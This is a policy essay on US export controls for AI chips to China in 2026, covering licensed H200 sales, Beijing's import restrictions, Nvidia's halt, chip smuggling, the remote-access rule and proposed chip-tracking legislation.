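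Astral Codex Ten replies to a similar argument, that the US should sell China some chips to keep the American lead modest, so that China doesn't panic and make chip self-sufficiency its highest priority. The post argues that anyone who believes this, or who worries about sabotage, can't also oppose AI safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink the American lead. If a smaller lead is safer, the US could slow its own projects without giving China anything.

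### The limits of the uranium comparison

The Strategy compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, while Amodei compares them to finished nuclear weapons. The uranium comparison is better, but it supports tracking chips more than refusing to sell them.

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium, which many countries mine. American Compass reports that TSMC makes 80 to 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed for the very best. A few governments acting together could therefore limit the supply of chips more thoroughly than the supply of uranium.

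Chips also wear out and become obsolete, while enriched uranium stays usable for far longer. A chip sale could still do lasting harm, because at the rate of improvement Egan reported, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall 64-fold in four years. Even if half of a shipment of H200s had failed by then, the other half could train a model that would have needed 32 times the original shipment at the time of sale.

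Enrichment levels roughly separate civilian from military uses of uranium. Most reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons need around 90, so inspectors can measure whether a country is moving from one to the other. Chips have no similar dividing line, because the same H200 can run a translation service or help train a superintelligence.

Companies make millions of chips for profit and want to sell as many as they can. Few businesses would lose much from a ban on trading weapons-grade uranium, but Nvidia estimates the cost of losing the Chinese market at tens of billions of dollars a year. Amodei thinks the money in AI is the main reason governments find it so hard to impose any restraint. A policy of denial has to withstand that pressure every year and under every president, because sellers can ship the chips if the government gives in even once.

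Finally, China already has both uranium and AI chips. It has been a nuclear power since 1964, and the US doesn't try to stop it from having uranium. It has chips equivalent to about two million H100s and makes more each year, so withholding American chips can only limit its supply. Countries also trade reactor fuel under inspection, so someone who took the comparison seriously might accept licensed H200 sales if Beijing let inspectors check the chips.

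## What happened to the sales in 2026

By the end of May 2026, the US had licensed nearly 880,000 AI chips for sale to China, about as many as analysts had expected the January rule to allow. Few of them reached the Chinese mainland, because Beijing refused to let in large shipments, and in November Nvidia stopped sending them. Chinese companies also had computing power that the licences didn't cover, from smuggled chips and chips they rented in other countries.

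### What Washington approved

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence figures on 19 November 2026, using his authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The figures cover December 2025 through May 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number from the same records.

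The approvals come close to CNAS's estimate that the volume limit would allow the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. If CNAS was right, BIS licensed almost the full allowance within a few months and couldn't have approved many of the other 2.5 million chips requested without breaking its own rule. The applications suggest that CFR's scenario of three million H200s was a reasonable guess at demand, although some companies may have asked for more than they expected to get.

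BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That is about 31 percent of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Approving sales to them appears to conflict with the rule against military use, although Inquisitr noted that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

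In July, Reuters reported that three more Chinese firms, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, had since received permission to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, so the total is probably higher than the committee's figure.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November, cites three people who said BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The sources are anonymous. The January rule leaves a lot to officials' judgement, such as whether a Chinese cloud company can screen its customers, and staff who have to hurry are more likely to accept the exporter's word. That doesn't necessarily make a fast approval wrong.

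### "Minimal exports"

Reuters found in May that BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200 but that no chips had been delivered, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Shipments had begun by July. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

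This was probably true, but it was a weak defence of the licensing policy. Kessler's bureau had already approved almost 880,000 chips, and so few had arrived mainly because China was refusing them. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), a brief from a think tank that opposes the sales, complained that Kessler had played down the security risk while leaving open the possibility of approving more.

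Democrats on the committee also criticised BIS for not adding Chinese companies to its export control list, the Entity List. Gregory Meeks pointed out that BIS hadn't added one since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the Commerce Department was holding back more than 100 proposed additions, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. This affects H200 sales directly, because the January rule bars companies on the Entity List from buying the chips or using them remotely. As long as DeepSeek stays off the list, BIS can consider a licence for it.

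### Beijing's import block

Every H200 purchase also needs approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The agency approved almost no purchases in the first half of 2026. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they might be allowed to buy limited quantities for training AI models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

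That division makes sense for China. The H200 trains models nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and Huawei's chips have been unreliable for training, as DeepSeek found. Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips, and every company that moves it gives Huawei revenue and a reason to fix its software. Beijing was in effect using imports to fill the gap in its own industry and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei. Lutnick had hoped to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips, but Beijing's policy limited that dependence to training, where China had the fewest alternatives.

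In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. These were the first deliveries of any size to the mainland. The newspaper put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips and said that Beijing wanted most of them to stay outside the mainland, with regulators steering buyers towards Hong Kong. (The committee's records later showed 150,000 for Tencent, so the allowance was higher for at least one company.)

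Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong couldn't power the licensed chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. The condition may therefore have worked largely as a refusal, even though it looked like a compromise.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. One source said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and three said small quantities had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing still hadn't approved large-scale imports.

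The Hong Kong stock appears to conflict with Kessler's testimony, because Quaggin reported that Kessler's "very small quantity" covered both Hong Kong and the mainland. But most of the chips may have arrived after mid-July, or Kessler may not have counted chips in storage.

The chips' location matters more to Beijing than to Washington. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the US can no longer withhold a chip that has reached a Hong Kong warehouse. If the figure of 600,000 is right, Hong Kong held about two thirds as many chips as BIS had licensed by May, and Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time.

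A developer can attempt much more with 600,000 chips than with 10,000. In the earlier example, 100,000 H200s took 146 days to complete a training run a little smaller than the estimate for Grok 4. A company with 10,000 would need four years for the same run. With enough electricity, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could complete six such runs at once in 146 days.

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker model that complies with the export limits. At sticker prices, the order was worth over $35 billion. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing had told companies not to buy a similar card in 2025. But the size of the order suggests that licensed H200s were only a small part of what the three companies wanted from Nvidia.

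### How many chips $2.4 billion buys

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October 2026. Nvidia's Colette Kress gave the figure on an earnings call on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales were about 48 times what the company had earned from licensed H20s in the same quarter of 2025, but only 2 percent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion in the 2026 quarter.

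Kress didn't say how many chips this was. If Nvidia charged $30,000 for each H200, which is an assumption, then:

$2,400,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

The revenue would equal sales of 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, or 60,000 at $40,000. If Nvidia added the full 25 percent tariff to a price of $30,000, the number would be 64,000. Some of the revenue may have come from the boards that connect the chips.

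An actual price from China gives a lower estimate of the number of chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found a university procurement notice from 21 October listing two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, a little over $60,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 40,000 chips. But in a shortage, part of what buyers pay goes to dealers rather than Nvidia, so this estimate is better treated as a minimum.

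An estimate of 80,000 is consistent with deliveries of 10,000 each to several companies, plus some chips that customers had paid for and left in Hong Kong. It is too low for Nvidia to have sold most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong during the quarter, since all 600,000 would have brought in $18 billion at $30,000 each. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built mostly for Chinese customers, so Nvidia or its partners probably still owned much of the stock.

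### Nvidia's halt

On the same call, Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's import block could explain why Nvidia stopped shipping chips, since hundreds of thousands were already waiting in Hong Kong and the company had little reason to send more. But Washington was also becoming less friendly to the sales. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported six days before the call that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled curbs on Nvidia's China sales that Trump had approved three times. Nvidia might have stopped to avoid shipping chips just before the rules changed, or officials might have asked it to stop. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

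Nvidia could afford the halt. At a conference on 1 December, Kress, by then only finance chief again, said that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls, and repeated a forecast that revenue would grow by about 75 percent in the next financial year (EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026)).

### Which government held the chips back

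The numbers fall sharply between an application in Washington and a data centre in China:

| Stage | Chips | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell, December to May | 3.4 million | Nvidia, AMD and their customers |
| BIS approved, December to May | 879,868 | Washington |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 | Beijing kept them off the mainland |
| Beijing's possible total for approvals, reported in July | under 200,000 | Beijing |
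| Nvidia's licensed sales, late July to late October | about 80,000, assuming $30,000 each | Both governments |
| Reported deliveries to the mainland | about 10,000 each for several companies | Both governments |

The first two rows include AMD's chips, and the last four cover only Nvidia's. The Hong Kong and delivery figures come from unnamed sources.

Washington approved about a quarter of the chips companies applied to sell, and Nvidia then sold about a tenth as many as Washington had approved. Beijing's import restrictions were therefore the binding limit on H200 sales. If Beijing had allowed imports freely, China could have received something like 880,000 chips, but it probably received less than a tenth of that. The 880,000 chips would have provided roughly as much processing power as Huawei was expected to produce in the whole year.

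US policy still affected sales, even of the H200. Without the US volume limit, Nvidia might have built far more H200s and offered them at a discount, and Beijing would have had to resist stronger pressure from its own companies. The US ban was clearly the main barrier to Blackwell sales. In October, a mainland seller offered Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each, over three times the price of an H200 server, so there was evidently demand for them in mainland China.

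Beijing's refusal makes the 2025 decision less harmful than critics feared, since most of the increase in China's compute that they predicted didn't happen in 2026. But it doesn't vindicate the officials who made the decision, because they wanted China to buy the chips. The policy was intended to keep Chinese developers on American hardware, and its supporters have to explain why it should count as a success when so little of that hardware arrived.

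### Smuggled chips

In April 2026, after a classified briefing on chip controls, Mast and House Intelligence Committee chair Rick Crawford accused China of using "smuggling, distillation, and remote access" to get American technology (Mast and Crawford 2026). Compute obtained through smuggling or remote access isn't counted under the H200 licences.

Smuggling has probably given China much more compute than licensed sales have. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about eight times the computing power of the 80,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold under licence in the 2026 quarter. Epoch's range is wide, but even the low end, 290,000, is more than three times as large.

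Prosecutions cover only a small part of chip smuggling. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved H200 sales to China, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that is around 5,300 chips, less than one percent of Epoch's median estimate. Cases like this prove that smuggling happens, but they are little help in estimating how much gets through.

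Prices are a better sign of whether smugglers can meet demand. In October a mainland seller was asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If smuggled chips were plentiful, the price of an older chip like the H200 should have fallen. Chinese demand for AI computing was also growing quickly, so the rise doesn't mean that smuggling had declined, but it suggests that the controls, together with Beijing's import block, were making compute scarce and expensive.

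The licence system itself may have brought Nvidia into contact with smugglers. Mast's committee reported that Nvidia's applications included requests to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help sell chips to Chinese companies. The committee described these intermediaries only as possible fronts, and its announcement doesn't show that BIS approved them. But the accuracy of a licence record depends on the honesty of the companies named in it. If a middleman diverts half a shipment, the record will still show the full number of chips at the declared data centre.

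Investigators also may not have been able to work freely. According to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), Commerce Department investigators on a case involving the company Megaspeed learned that they had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, after Nvidia's lawyer had called him. The department hasn't said who gave the order. YAC News is a small outlet, and restricting contact with a company is less serious than ordering investigators to drop a case. Still, Kessler's bureau was both licensing Nvidia's sales and investigating where its chips had gone, and an official with influence over both could be tempted to protect the sales.

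At the July hearing, Republican Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why the bureau's May guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwells they might have obtained "through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves. Huizenga called the answer unacceptable. Few companies in China are likely to report an illegal Blackwell, because they would risk a penalty and reveal what they have, when by staying silent they may keep using a chip they can't legally replace.

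### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train a model without owning AI chips or bringing them into China. It can rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its training data over the internet, and download the finished model. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The company can then run the model in China on Huawei chips or H20s.

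A Chinese company that rents chips instead of buying H200s can use Blackwells, which it couldn't legally import, and doesn't need permission from China's planning agency to bring in hardware. BIS had noticed the problem by 2023, when it asked cloud companies for comments on remote use, but no general rule prohibited such use for the next three years.

On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS hadn't used the word superintelligence to justify its 2022 and 2023 controls. In the announcement, the word seems to be mostly a new label for AI, since BIS also praises the "global adoption" of the same technology, and superintelligence in the strict sense isn't something companies already rent out.

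More unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The announcement came four days after the report that Lutnick had stalled Trump's chip curbs. Together, the timing and the authorship suggest that the White House bypassed the Commerce Department, although no official has confirmed this.

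The legal difficulty with remote use is that export controls apply to goods, and renting a chip doesn't move one. The rule gets around this by controlling what the chips are for. Under Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm, it has two main requirements for data centres:

- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
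- Advanced chips need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but the seller must report the shipment.

The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for several dozen other countries, which had been in doubt since BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 20,000 Blackwells and plans to rent most of them to ByteDance. Its supplier now needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and would need one because of the ByteDance contract even if the data centre were in a country not on the list. An American cloud company building the same data centre could avoid the licence requirement for Malaysia but could still need a licence to rent the chips to ByteDance.

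Much depends on what counts as "significant". A high threshold would let a Chinese developer split its work among several smaller providers, but a low one would burden data centres that have a few ordinary Chinese customers. The developer could also rent through a company that hides its Chinese parent, so operators have to find out who their customers really are. They are better placed than BIS to do this, but they lose revenue if they look too closely.

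### Tracking smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips fail the first of the four tests almost by definition, because the US doesn't know who has them or where they are. The Strategy measures compute security by counting these chips. Licensing H200s could have reduced their number by giving buyers a legal alternative, but Beijing's block prevented much of that reduction. The indirect shipments of H200s in 2026 suggest that some buyers turned to middlemen even for a chip the US was willing to license.

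Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are much easier to locate. An operator in Malaysia or Singapore knows what it bought and where its servers are, and American officials are more likely to be allowed to visit a data centre there than in Hangzhou. Someone who cared only about the location of chips might prefer Chinese companies to rent abroad instead of importing H200s. But the user of a rented chip is harder to identify. The new rule helps with this, since a supplier that applies for a licence will have to address who the data centre serves.

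The rogue-actor test gives a different result. Smugglers charge close to $900,000 for an H200 server, so most buyers will be companies, universities or governments. Terrorist groups would struggle to run a large cluster even if they could afford one. North Korea could probably do both, and a middleman who already lies on customs forms is unlikely to ask how the chips will be used. There is no public sign that many smuggled H200s have gone to North Korea, but smuggled sales lack records, which makes them dangerous and would make such a transfer hard to notice.

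Renting chips is easier for a small group than smuggling them because it needs no warehouse, engineers or power supply. The group might need only a false name, a credit card and a few hundred chips for a couple of weeks. The November rule does relatively little to prevent this because it covers companies from embargoed countries that use a significant amount of compute. It would probably catch ByteDance training a large model before it caught a small extremist group using a front company in Europe. The rule fits the aim of denying China compute better than the Strategy's aim of keeping AI from terrorists. That second aim would require identity checks on every customer whose work could be dangerous.

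### The defence bill and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track AI chips abroad, comes closest to the Strategy's proposals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. Mast said in the committee's announcement that if the US was going to export advanced chips, it needed confidence that the Chinese military wouldn't end up with them. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a $1.2 trillion defence bill that included the act, according to Forkast.

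By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the chip measures in the final bill, but Congress hadn't yet passed it, so BIS had no legal duty to make sellers track their chips.

Location checks would be most useful against smuggling. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, and a signal travelling at the speed of light takes more than 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. If an owner says a chip is in Singapore but the chip always takes at least that long to respond to a landmark there, it is almost certainly somewhere else. According to the Strategy, the checks would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, so they would struggle to tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen, about 30 kilometres away. The US might not notice if the chips stored in Hong Kong were moved to the mainland.

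Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, part of which senators also wanted in the defence bill, would require licences for re-exports and transfers within a country as well as for exports (Roll Call, 2026). Because American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, handing an H200 stored in Hong Kong to a new owner in Shenzhen could count as a transfer within China and so need a licence. Enforcing this would be difficult without inspectors or much more precise location checks.

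The version of Mast's proposal that he submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also addresses pressure inside the government. The Commerce Department would have to consult Congress and win a majority vote on an interagency export committee before certain changes to the definition of a covered chip took effect. That would make it harder for one department to loosen the limits by itself, though it wouldn't necessarily stop an official from hurrying an individual licence. The 30-day notice in the OVERWATCH Act would do more about individual licences. With it, Congress would have learned of the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba before BIS issued them, and the public might not have had to wait until November for the numbers.
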